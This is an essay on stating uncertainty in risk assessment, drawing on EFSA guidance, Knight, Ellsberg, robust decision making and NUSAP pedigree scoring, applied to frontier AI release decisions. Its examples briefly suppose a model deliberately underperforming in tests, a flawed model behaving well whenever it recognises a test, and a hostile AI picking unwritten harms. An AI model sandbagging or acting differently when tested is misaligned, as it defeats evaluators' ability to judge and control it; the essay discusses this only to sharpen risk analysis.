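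The probability then applies to a conditional conclusion, which holds only if the assumptions are true. In 2008 EFSA assessed melamine, an industrial chemical, in food. Its estimates for a high-exposure scenario exceeded the tolerable daily intake, but it stated that it did not know whether such a scenario might occur in Europe. Officials therefore had to find that out elsewhere.

Readers can easily forget the condition. Suppose a developer reports a 1% probability of serious harm, provided that its model did not deliberately underperform in tests. A board member who sees a 10% chance that it did, and a 50% chance of harm in that case, should arrive at

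0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 50% = 5.9%

The 1% is correct for what it covers, but it is not the risk of releasing the model. An assessor could also keep an awkward uncertainty out of the headline figure by declaring it impossible to quantify. EFSA makes this harder by requiring assessors to explain why they can't quantify it, though a determined assessor could still do it.

If a conclusion would depend too heavily on assumptions, the assessors should consider whether to offer one at all. EFSA accepts "inconclusive" as a finding. It gives its staff the example of an opinion on zearalenone (a toxin from mould) in animal feed, where the experts had too little data to reach a conclusion for cattle, ducks, horses and several other animals. The agency tells assessors to explain which uncertainties prevented a conclusion and to report whatever the science supports.

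EFSA does not require assessments to describe unknown unknowns, because nobody can list them and they affect every assessment. It expects decision-makers to bear them in mind without a reminder in each report, perhaps by treating a novel problem more cautiously than one that scientists have studied for decades. A reminder would still be worth including in assessments of frontier AI.

Some laws require a yes-or-no answer. For these cases, EFSA uses "practical certainty", a probability close enough to 0% or 100% for the decision at hand. Decision-makers set or agree on the level because it depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose they choose 95%. If the assessors are 97% sure that a product meets the safety criterion, they can state in the summary that it does. If the assessors are only 90% sure, they report that they cannot conclude. In both cases, they must record their reasoning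 somewhere in the document.

AI developers already make decisions of this kind without stating the probability they require. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, it had in effect failed to reach practical certainty that the model was below the threshold. If the company had said in advance that it required 95% or 99% certainty, outsiders would know what "cannot rule out" meant.

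### The trial and the objections

EFSA called its 2016 draft "a work in progress" and had its scientists test it for a year. Ten panels applied it in 13 case studies, and 72 assessors and risk managers met in June 2017 to discuss their experience. They had found the work difficult and time-consuming, but useful for making the assessments more transparent and scientifically stronger. The main change EFSA then made was to move the theory into the supporting opinion and write a short guide with flow charts, because the draft was too long to work from.

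Benford and colleagues list and answer more than twenty objections from the consultation, the trial and the literature, many of them about expert judgement. Some critics complained that subjective probabilities are unscientific. Benford and colleagues reply that scientists also use judgement when they choose data and models, and that stating a probability at least makes that judgement explicit. They advise experts who find a single number too precise to give a range, and to widen the range if they doubt it. Other critics said they could not give the probability that a model is correct. Benford and colleagues answer that no model is entirely correct, so it is more useful to ask how far its result might be from the real value. They also respond to followers of Knight, who hold that uncertainty is by definition unquantifiable, by pointing out that Knight himself recognised subjective probability.

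An assessor may cite "lack of evidence" as a reason not to give a probability. According to the guidance, an assessor who really has no evidence cannot draw a scientific conclusion either. A developer that maintains it knows too little to give even a rough range therefore has no scientific basis for calling a risk "very low".

These replies make a good case for stating probabilities, but they don't show that the probabilities are accurate. Widening a range protects against false precision, but it doesn't help much if all the experts share the same mistaken view, and rare catastrophes provide too few outcomes to expose the mistake.

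### Critics and users

Lofstedt and Bouder published their criticism in 2017, so it concerns the drafts, not the final text. They interviewed 51 policy-makers and regulators and reviewed studies of how the public reacts to uncertainty. In research by Johnson and Slovic, some people thought an agency less competent or less honest when it discussed its uncertainty, and 65% said they would assume the worst when scientists disagreed. EFSA hoped to gain trust by being open, but in 2010, 64% of Europeans already trusted agencies like it to inform them accurately. Lofstedt and Bouder thought EFSA might have more to lose than to gain.

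They also feared that including a list of doubts in every opinion would make it easier to misuse scientific uncertainty. Opponents of climate policy had long cited it as a reason to delay, and campaigners against hormone-disrupting chemicals had cited it as a reason for bans. Regulators might then gradually start banning whatever could conceivably do harm, instead of asking how likely the harm was.

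EFSA's Scientific Committee replied that closer scrutiny was a reason to improve its assessments and communication, not to limit transparency. It added that precaution is a matter for decision-makers, who would apply it better if they knew how large the uncertainty was. I find this a convincing defence of doing the analysis, but it doesn't answer the evidence about public reactions. The critics' request to test the messages on real audiences before relying on them was reasonable. They welcomed EFSA's decision to fund such research, and agreed that uncertainty analysis belongs inside risk assessment. In 2019 Hart, Maxim and colleagues produced a separate *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, with advice for both communicators and assessors.

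Officials needed help as well, and in November 2021 EFSA and the Commission's health and food safety department (DG SANTE) held a training workshop for risk managers, according to EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*. Sahlin, Hart and Zilliacus (2022) report in *Degree of certainty in scientific advice* that 76 people attended, including 28 from DG SANTE and 22 risk managers from national institutions. They spent one half-day on decisions and another on communication. Nearly four years after the guidance came out, its main readers were still learning to use the results. AI companies should expect their boards and regulators to need similar training.

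The best-known test of the approach came in April 2023, when an EFSA panel re-evaluated bisphenol A, a chemical found in some plastics and can linings. The most sensitive effect the panel identified was a change in certain immune cells in mice. The panel estimated a 57–73% probability that some other health effect begins at a lower dose. It therefore applied an extra safety factor of 2, which halved the new limit. The resulting tolerable daily intake was 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, about 20,000 times lower than the limit EFSA had set in 2015.

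Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed and proposed 200 nanograms, a thousand times more. The extra factor of 2 explains almost none of that gap. Much of the dispute was about whether the change in the mice's immune cells is a sign of harm to people. EFSA stated its probability explicitly, and its effect on the limit was easy to trace, but the two agencies disagreed over an earlier choice about which evidence counted. AI assessors can expect the same problem when they disagree about whether a laboratory test provides any evidence about real attackers.

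### What AI developers could adopt

Developers could do much of this without new science. For example, they could stop describing unquantified doubts with words that imply a size, as Anthropic does when it rates the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low (with substantial uncertainty)". If its experts know that the uncertainty is substantial, they know enough to give a wide probability range, such as 1–20%. Otherwise, under EFSA's rule they would drop "substantial" and describe what they could not assess. Where tests can't settle a question, developers could call the result "inconclusive", which is more honest than a reassuring label.

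Other parts of EFSA's guidance depend on conditions that AI risk assessment does not meet. The field has no calibrated standard procedures, and EFSA's clear separation between assessors and decision-makers is missing when a company assesses its own product.

The scale itself also needs changing, because its lowest range is much too wide for catastrophes. "Almost impossible" covers every probability from 0% to 1%. For a mild and reversible harm, it may not matter where in that range the truth lies. Now take a catastrophe that would kill ten million people, and assume that its yearly probability is known and stays the same, and that the years are independent:

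| Yearly probability | Chance of at least one in 30 years | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.003% | 10 |

All four rows get the same label, though the first is ten thousand times as dangerous as the last. A rise of 50%, which Anthropic counts as a "very large increase", could take the probability from 0.4% to 0.6% without changing the label. Small risks can also add up. If a company examines ten threat models and rates each at 0–1%, the probability that at least one of them leads to disaster could be as high as 10%.

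EFSA lets assessors write their own ranges, so an AI developer could split the lowest one into 0.1–1%, 0.01–0.1% and so on. Choosing between them is hard to defend. Hardly anyone can intuitively judge the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the number has to come from a calculation, and small results are very sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose a disaster requires three failures, with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.01%. If one underlying cause can produce them together, the chance could be as high as 2%, or 200 times as high.

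Even a very confident expert runs into a limit. Suppose she is 99% sure that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%, and can say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the overall probability is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

Nearly all of the total probability comes from the possibility that her analysis is wrong. To bring the total below 0.1%, she would need to be more than 99.9% sure of her analysis or have evidence about what happens if it fails. Without either, she can't honestly claim one of the finer ranges, even if her calculation gives a result to many decimal places.

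## Recording what no probability can be defended for

The expert who is 99% sure of her analysis must still record something for the 1% chance that it is wrong. The calculation treated that 1% as certain catastrophe, which gives a worst case rather than what she believes. Economists and statisticians have argued for a century over whether someone in her position always has a probability to report if pressed. The answer affects what an assessor may leave blank and what should go there instead.

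### Knight's estimates

Knight sorted probabilities into three types by how people arrive at them. An a priori probability comes from reasoning about equal chances, as with a fair die. A statistical probability comes from counting, as when an insurer records how many buildings burn each year. An estimate has neither basis, because there is no valid class of similar cases to count. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer calculates as carefully as possible, but the decision is so unlike others that past cases can't show how likely the judgement is to be wrong.

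Knight's view is milder than the phrase "Knightian uncertainty" suggests. He accepted that a manufacturer judges both the probability of success and how far to trust that judgement, and he thought action depends as much on the second judgement as on the first. He also regarded the gap between estimates and statistical probabilities as a matter of degree. He even wrote that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to the conduct of someone facing a single case in isolation.

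Knight also noticed that people often decide how far to trust someone's judgement by how well that person has judged other things. He thought a great many decisions rest on this, although nobody can turn it into a definite statistic. An AI developer could still use its forecasters' records as a rough guide. No AI system has caused a pandemic, but the developer can check how well its forecasters predicted last year's test results. Knight added that people judge such ability within a more or less defined field, so a good record on test results is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting pandemics.

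### Probability as a betting rate

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed a theory that leaves little room for unmeasurable uncertainty. They defined a person's probability by the bets the person will accept. Someone who regards 2 to 1 as fair odds against an event gives it a probability of 1/3, whether or not anything similar has ever happened. The event only has to be defined clearly enough for both sides to agree who won the bet.

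De Finetti argued that betting rates must obey the rules of probability, because anyone whose rates break them can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose an assessor will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if a model has a hidden goal, and $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. If she buys both, she pays $120 and collects $100, so she loses $20 whether or not the model has a hidden goal.

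Savage started from rules for rational choice and showed that anyone who follows them acts as though they assigned probabilities to events. The most important rule, the "sure-thing principle", is that if two options pay the same amount in some circumstance, that amount should not affect the choice between them. If people follow such rules, much, perhaps all, of what Knight called unmeasurable uncertainty can be measured.

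### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg tested this claim with imaginary bets. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
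| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II, and IV to III. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring I to II implies that

P(red) > P(black)

and preferring IV to III implies that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red)

The choices also break the sure-thing principle, since bets III and IV are just bets I and II with $100 added for yellow.

Ellsberg's second version used two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people he asked preferred to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. Knight had imagined nearly the same case, and thought that someone who did not know the mix would have to act as if the chances were equal. Knight, who introduced the distinction, had therefore underrated its effect on behaviour.

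Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to people under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he also cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that supported him. When he pointed out that their answers conflicted with Savage's rules, some people changed their answers, but a number of thoughtful people, including Savage himself, kept theirs.

Ellsberg attributed the pattern to what he called ambiguity, which depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information about the odds, and on how far the sources agree. He expected ambiguity to be high for the results of research and development and for the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. An AI threat model usually involves both. According to the abstract of Ellsberg's paper, people facing high ambiguity act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates.

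A simple rule of this kind gives 75% of the weight to the best estimate and 25% to the worst case. Bet I is worth $33 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Bet II is worth $33 if black and yellow are equally common but nothing if there are no black balls, so its weighted value is 0.75 × $33 = $25. Bet III is worth $67 on the best estimate and $33 in the worst case, so its weighted value is $58. Bet IV is worth $67 whatever the mix. Someone who follows the rule picks I over II and IV over III, as many of Ellsberg's subjects did.

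Savage's followers can reply that these people are making a common mistake. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) strengthened that reply by finding that the dislike of unknown odds seems to disappear when people judge one bet alone instead of comparing it with a clearer one. A preference that depends on which other bet is on offer is a poor foundation for a theory of rational choice. But if the finding carries over to risk reports, readers who see only one weakly supported probability, with no better-supported one beside it, may not discount it at all.

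Ellsberg's subjects knew some probabilities but not others. They knew that the chance of drawing red was exactly 1/3 and the chance of drawing black or yellow was exactly 2/3, but not how the 2/3 was split between black and yellow. Assessors of AI systems often have partial knowledge too, and a record that allows only a single probability or a blank will omit it.

### Undefined questions and unknown odds

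Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, classified situations by how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the likelihoods. As *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* recounts, this gives four conditions, which he called risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance.

| | Outcomes clear | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods known** | Risk: how often a filter misses requests of a known kind | Ambiguity: people will almost certainly hand more decisions to AI next year, but they disagree on whether that is a loss of control |
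| **Likelihoods not known** | Uncertainty: whether an attack using AI will cost $1 billion next year | Ignorance: harms from a kind of system that nobody has yet built |

Stirling and Ellsberg use "ambiguity" differently. Ellsberg meant poor information about the odds, so his urn belongs under "uncertainty" in this table. An assessor who calls a risk "ambiguous" should therefore explain which sense they mean. Stirling also thought that the boundaries between the categories were blurred and that new knowledge can undermine what people believed they knew. For example, a developer investigating an odd test result may start by asking about likelihood and end up asking what the model was doing.

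EFSA has a simpler division. Benford and colleagues give two reasons why an uncertainty may go unquantified. Assessors may be unable to define the question, so nobody can quantify the answer. Or the question may be well defined, but an assessor cannot make any quantitative judgement with the evidence available at the time. They note that some writers call both kinds "deep" uncertainty, which arises most often in novel or complex problems.

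An undefined question needs rewording, as "meaningful uplift" did, while a well-defined question needs more evidence or a different expert. EFSA agrees with the subjectivists on well-defined questions, but Benford and colleagues also treat uncertainty as personal and temporary. A statement that an uncertainty cannot be quantified should therefore name the assessors and give the date, since a colleague with better information might give a range a month later.

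### Alternatives to a single probability

An interval is the nearest substitute for a single probability. An assessor who gives a probability of 10% to 40% will pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, and will sell one for $40 or more. She does not trade at prices in between. She avoids the sure loss in de Finetti's trap because she never pays more for a pair of opposite tickets than they are certain to return. However, she can't settle a decision that depends on whether the probability is above or below 25%.

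Separate intervals can lose information about how events are related. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3, and so does the chance of yellow, but the two chances add up to exactly 2/3. Suppose assessors think there is a 30% chance that attackers will succeed by one of two routes, which cannot both happen, but have no idea how to divide that 30% between the routes. If they record only "0–30%" for each, a reader who adds the upper limits will get 60%, so the assessors should also record the 30% total.

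When experts disagree about how something works, the record can list their rival models, each with its own result. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to weight the models as well. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* contrasts Morgan and colleagues, who would put probabilities on alternative models, with Kandlikar and colleagues, who proposed a qualitative scale of confidence based on expert agreement and the quality of the evidence. Weights are helpful if the experts can explain them. If three models are weighted equally only because there are three experts, adding a fourth expert who shares the first one's view would change the answer without adding any evidence.

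Assessors who can't assign probabilities even to the separate models can still describe scenarios. Readers may fill in the missing likelihoods, often by assuming that the middle scenario is the most probable, so assessors should state that they have not ranked the scenarios by likelihood. They can also record which assumptions would change the decision. This may be the most useful thing to record, because they can do it without knowing whether the assumptions are true.

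### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation built a method called robust decision making around that last idea. Analysts ordinarily settle the probabilities first and then find the best option, but in this method they start from the options. Kutej and Rass mention it as one of several approaches to severe uncertainty, but leave it out of their main comparison because it only partly fits everyday risk management.

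The participants first agree on the options, the goals, the uncertain factors and one or more models that connect them. A computer then calculates how each option performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors, without assuming that any combination is more likely than another. Analysts search the results for conditions in which an option does badly and describe them as simply as they can, for example "the option fails when attackers adapt within a week". The participants compare the options' weaknesses, improve the options or invent new ones, and run the analysis again. They wait until near the end to ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change their choice.

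In a simple example, a developer can either publish a model's weights for anyone to download or host the model on its own servers. The model may have a dangerous flaw that testing missed. If it has no flaw, publishing is worth $100 million to society and hosting $80 million. If it has one, publishing costs society $2 billion because nobody can recall the weights, while hosting costs $100 million because the developer can withdraw the model. Three experts give different probabilities for the flaw. The first expects training to have removed it, the second relies on faults found in earlier models, and the third thinks a flawed model would behave well whenever it recognised a test.

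| Probability of a flaw | Average result of publishing | Average result of hosting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (first expert) | +$98 million | +$80 million |
| 2% (second expert) | +$58 million | +$76 million |
| 20% (third expert) | −$320 million | +$44 million |

Hosting does reasonably well whichever expert is right. If the first expert is right, hosting does about $18 million worse than publishing, but if the third is right, publishing does $364 million worse than hosting. The two options break even when the probability of a flaw is about 1%. A director who thinks either the first or the third expert is right, and wants to publish, must think the third is more than 95% likely to be wrong. The board can discuss whether anyone believes that without agreeing on a probability for the flaw.

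A choice is robust only within the chosen range of probabilities and the chosen decision model. If the probability of a flaw were above 44%, hosting would also do harm on average, and the developer should withhold the AI model. The result also depends on a quick withdrawal. If the developer reacted so slowly that a flaw cost $1 billion under hosting, the average result at a 20% probability of a flaw would be a loss of $136 million. The developer can rehearse a withdrawal next week, which is easier than finding out which expert is right about the flaw.

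The method doesn't help assessors who refuse to exclude anything. If the range is wide enough, every option except doing nothing fails somewhere in it, and the table omits the drawbacks of doing nothing.

### Pricing imagined catastrophes

All these methods depend on somebody having thought of the harm. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to identify more of the harms that frontier AI might cause and then quantify them. They argue that a drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and only has to estimate how often a drug causes it, whereas nobody can list the harms that advanced AI might cause. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

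Their model is the US government's terrorism insurance programme. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack had ever happened. The request specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers could work out which customers would be affected.

For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order, and when someone could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often such an event might occur and how much damage it would do. The organisers would combine these estimates with those for events that have already happened, publish the result, and commission another story. Each round moves an event from those that "God alone knows" to those people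 have imagined.

In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss from one type of event is its yearly rate λ multiplied by its average damage ξ. If an analyst who does no systematic speculation has only a probability π of thinking of the event, the analyst's estimate will on average fall short by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose underwriters expect an event to happen once in 200 years and cause $40 billion in damage. The expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of the event will, on average, leave out $150 million of that annual loss.

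The formula is less persuasive than it looks because it measures the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate, not the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimates of damage but assume that these errors average out to zero. That assumption would fail if underwriters all misunderstood AI in the same way. The Atlanta exercise doesn't settle the matter either, because insurers were asked how much they would lose if the bomb went off, not the probability of the attack, which is harder to estimate.

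Detail in a story helps underwriters estimate damage, but each added detail makes that exact story less likely. An attack on a named corner at a named hour has a probability close to zero, so underwriters need to judge the whole class of events that the story stands for. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much of a narrative underwriters need for that.

Keeping the two groups separate is the best feature of the design. People who write frightening stories may come to believe them, but an underwriter who didn't help write them can call one nearly impossible. The stories may also be useful when the estimates are poor. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Whatever the attack's probability, a reader can see that monitoring the first requests to the model could trigger checks on laboratories.

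Carpenter and colleagues admit that real attacks may come in clusters after a new discovery, while their basic model treats them as independent. They suggest keeping some scenarios private because a hostile AI system might choose harms that people have not written about. They also accept that analysts who speculate a lot may grow overconfident about what they have still not imagined. The proposal is theoretical so far, and they think trying it is the best way to find out whether it is worthless.

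### Choosing between a number and a refusal

Developers can use deep uncertainty as an excuse for not doing the work of assessing a risk. A developer that declines to estimate a probability must still decide whether to release the model. In the example above, publishing the weights makes sense on average only if the probability of a flaw is below about 1%. A developer that publishes them and says the probability is unknowable has acted as though someone could defend "below 1%", and its board should ask who can defend it. Giving an interval from 0 to 1 doesn't justify the decision, since that interval is correct for every event and favours neither option.

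A forced number has a different fault, which is that it leaves out the reasoning needed to update it. The average of the three experts' probabilities is 7.4%, a figure none of them believes. It happens to favour hosting, so it does no damage to this decision. But if the developer then runs a thousand more ordinary tests and finds nothing wrong, the second expert will lower her estimate, while the third will hardly change hers because she expects a flawed model to pass. Someone who has only the 7.4% figure can't tell how far to lower it, or that one test the model could not recognise as a test would be more informative than the thousand.

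A practical way to choose is to have at least two assessors work separately from the same evidence. Each gives a probability range, the mechanism behind it and the finding that would change the range most. Someone else works out the probability at which the decision would change and compares the assessors' answers.

| What the comparison shows | What to write |
|---|---|
| All the ranges are on the same side of the tipping point | One range that covers them all |
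| The ranges reach both sides, but the assessors agree on the mechanism | The full range, the tipping point and the study most likely to narrow it |
| The ranges reach both sides because the assessors believe in different mechanisms | Each mechanism with its own range, no average, and any option that holds up under all of them |
| An assessor cannot exclude any value | No probability from that assessor, but scenarios and the assumptions that would change the decision |
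| The assessors cannot agree on what would settle the question | A reworded question or, if that fails, a statement that it is undefined |

The three experts' answers belong in the third row because the first is below the 1% tipping point, the other two are above it, and the experts disagree about how a flaw would arise and show itself. If all three had answered between 3% and 20%, a single range would have been enough for this decision, even with the same disagreement about mechanisms. At least one assessor should come from outside the company, since colleagues who trained the model together may agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

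## Rating the quality of the evidence with NUSAP

A probability range shows how unsure the assessors are, but not whether they based it on years of measurement or a short discussion. *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) proposed a notation that records this information next to the number. It is called NUSAP, after its five entries: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree.

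### The five entries

The numeral is usually an ordinary number, written no more precisely than the evidence allows. Adding five to an estimate of "a million" still leaves "a million". The unit can carry extra information, such as the year in which a sum of money was valued. The spread is the margin of error, such as "±50%" or "within a factor of 10". The assessment is an overall judgement of how far to rely on the number. It can be a word such as "optimistic", but is often a grade between 0 and 1. The pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced the number.

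Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, applied the notation to a forecast from the 1980s. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, had predicted that the Earth's average temperature would rise by between 1.6 and 4.5 °C over 40 years. In full, the entry is

3 °C ±50% [0.5] {2, 2, 2}

The three scores in the pedigree are each out of 4. Theory got 2 because the forecasters had computer models but no established theory to back them. Data got 2 because most of the inputs were calculated, not measured. The last score is for acceptance by other scientists, which Costanza and colleagues judged to be medium. The total is 6 out of a possible 12, which gives the grade of 0.5. (These scores are for the climate science of the 1980s, which had much less evidence than today's.)

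### Narrow ranges from weak methods

Costanza and colleagues explain the difference between spread and grade with a marksman whose sights are misaligned. His shots land close together but far from the bullseye, so the spread is small but the accuracy is poor. Researchers can't see the true value as a marksman can see the bullseye, so they can only inspect the sights, which here means judging the method. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, cautions in its guidance on uncertainty that people can estimate a systematic error well only in retrospect, "and then it can give surprises".

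A test of AI hiring software shows how much a result can depend on an assumption that its confidence interval doesn't cover. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed data on a language model that ranked the CVs of equally qualified white and Black men. They counted a ranking as discriminatory if one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the other's, a common rule of thumb in employment law. By that rule, 55.4% of the rankings were discriminatory, with a 95% confidence interval from 54.1% to 56.7%. But nobody has shown that 80% is the right cut-off, and with another common one, about 67%, the figure falls to 20.7%. Changing the cut-off therefore moves the result by almost 35 percentage points, although the confidence interval is less than three points wide.

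Conversely, a careful trial with few participants has a wide spread, but if it measures the right thing by a widely trusted method, it deserves a better grade than a huge survey that measured the wrong thing.

### Scoring the pedigree

The criteria vary with the kind of information. A widely used pedigree matrix, which PBL reproduces from work on pollution data, has four criteria. "Proxy" is how close the measured quantity is to the one people want to know. "Empirical basis" is how directly the number comes from observation. "Method" is how well experts in the field regard the procedure, and "validation" is how thoroughly someone has checked the result against independent data.

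| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The very quantity wanted | Controlled experiments or many direct measurements | Best practice in a mature field | Independent measurements of the same quantity over a long period |
| 3 | A close substitute | A few direct measurements, or uncontrolled field data | Reliable and common, or best practice in a young field | Independent measurements of something closely related |
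| 2 | Well correlated, but a different quantity | Indirect measurements or model results | Acceptable, with limited agreement about reliability | Comparison with data that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | An educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | None |

To get a single figure for the strength of an input, analysts divide the sum of its scores by the highest possible sum:

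strength = (proxy + empirical + method + validation) / 16

An input with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 therefore has a strength of 8/16 = 0.5.

The scores come from experts, and it matters how analysts ask for them. *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, by van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the interviewer first goes over common biases, such as overconfidence and sticking too closely to the first number that comes to mind. The expert then talks freely about the strengths and weaknesses of each input and scores it one criterion at a time. The expert gives a probability distribution for the input's value last, after thinking about what could be wrong with the number, which should discourage too narrow a range.

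### Paint fumes and the diagnostic diagram

The Dutch government monitors the volatile organic compounds (VOCs) that evaporate from paint. The yearly total comes from a short calculation based on paint sales, imports and the thinner that painters add. Van der Sluijs and colleagues had its inputs scored, with results that include these:

| Input | Proxy | Empirical | Method | Validation | Strength |
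|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Sales of industrial paint | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Amount of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Thinner added in industry | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| VOC content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

They also ran the experts' distributions through a Monte Carlo simulation. Total emissions for 1998 came to 52,000 tonnes, and a range of ±15% covered 95% of the simulated results. Someone who saw only that range might conclude that the figure needed no more work.

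The diagnostic diagram plots each input's strength against its influence, which is the share of the variance in the result that comes from that input. Inputs that are both weak and influential are the most dangerous. In the paint calculation, this was the VOC content of imported paint, which the analysts had simply assumed. The thinner used in industry and possible double counting between the import and sales statistics were also concerns.

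A weak input with little influence can stay as it is, because even a large error in it would hardly change the answer. Van der Sluijs and colleagues take the remaining spread in an influential, high-strength input to be real variation in the world, which research will not remove. That is often right, but a small sample of direct measurements also scores 3 for empirical basis under the matrix, and a bigger sample would narrow its spread.

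Analysts also need to agree on what "influence" means. It can mean how much the result changes when each input is changed by the same small percentage, or when each is moved across its plausible range, as in the ranking for the network attack. Experts using different measures will put the same input in different places on the diagram.

### Larger models and chains of assumptions

PBL lists as a weakness of NUSAP that it suits only simple calculations with few inputs, though it doubts that anyone can effectively analyse the uncertainty of complicated ones. Van der Sluijs and colleagues nevertheless applied NUSAP to TIMER, a model of the world's energy system that the IPCC used for greenhouse gas scenarios. TIMER has about 300 variables, too many for a panel to score, so the team first ran a sensitivity analysis to find those that most affected projected carbon dioxide emissions. They then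 took 39 of these, in 18 groups, to a workshop of 19 experts.

Three inputs fell close to the danger zone: changes in economic structure, population growth, and the rate at which energy efficiency would improve without pressure from prices. The team also noticed that the diagram could be wrong about an input's influence, because that influence is calculated with the model, and the model may represent a poorly understood input badly. The variable for the depletion of nuclear fuel, for example, had very low strength and only moderate influence, but its influence might have been higher in a better model. Weak inputs just outside the danger zone should therefore be re-examined.

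In the third case, the team scored assumptions instead of numbers. The Dutch environmental outlook uses a chain of models, and analysts must make many choices to fit one model's output to the next one's input. The criteria included whether an assumption is plausible, whether other experts would have made the same one, how many alternatives there were, and whether the analysts chose it because they were short of time or money. A workshop went through 23 assumptions behind a forecast of the growing season and picked seven to score. The weakest links included the choice of climate model and the assumption that the economic and emissions scenarios suited the purpose.

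The experts had to estimate the influence of each assumption, because testing an alternative often means building a new model. AI threat models pose the same difficulty, since many of their weakest parts are assumptions about what attackers or AI systems would do.

### Carrying grades through a calculation

Costanza and colleagues proposed rules for combining NUSAP grades, which would be of limited use if they were lost whenever someone did arithmetic with the numbers. When analysts add two numbers, the grade of the sum is the average of the two grades, weighted by the size of the numbers. When they multiply two numbers, the product takes the lower grade, on the principle that a result is only as reliable as its least reliable input.

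Subtraction needs special care because the combined error can be larger than the difference. Suppose 38% of novices complete a laboratory task with an AI model's help and 30% complete it without, and each figure is accurate to within 5 points. The estimated uplift is 8 points, but the errors could add up to 10, so the true uplift could be zero. The rule halves the grade when the difference is less than twice the average spread of the two numbers, as it is here, so two trials graded 0.8 would produce an uplift estimate graded 0.4.

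Costanza and colleagues applied the rules to an estimate of what an acre of Louisiana wetland is worth. One method added up what people would pay for the wetland's services, and the other worked from the solar energy it captures.

| Element | Value | Spread | Pedigree | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing, trapping, recreation and storm protection | $170 a year | ±20% | From the parts | 0.6 |
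| Value of keeping the wetland for possible future use, or just knowing it exists | $500 a year | ±50% | 1, 0, 1 | 0.2 |
| Total by willingness to pay | $700 a year | ±40% | From the parts | 0.3 |
| Total by captured energy | $700 a year | ±25% | 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two methods | $700 a year | ±30% | From the parts | 0.6 |
| Discount rate | 5% | ±50% | 1, 3, 1 | 0.4 |
| Present value | $15,000 | ±80% | From the parts | 0.4 |

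The original study had put question marks in the second row. With NUSAP, the analysts could enter a rough figure and mark it as rough. The table also shows where research would help. The estimate of present value is poor mainly because nobody knows the right discount rate, so another survey of shrimp catches would hardly improve it.

The grade of 0.6 for the average is harder to defend. It is higher than the grade of either method because Costanza and colleagues treat close agreement between independent estimates as evidence for both. That is reasonable in general, but these two methods agree only because of the $500 component, which has the worst pedigree in the table. Without it, the estimates would be $170 and $700. The corroboration formula does not account for this, so an analyst has to look at the components to notice it.

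### Trials in food safety

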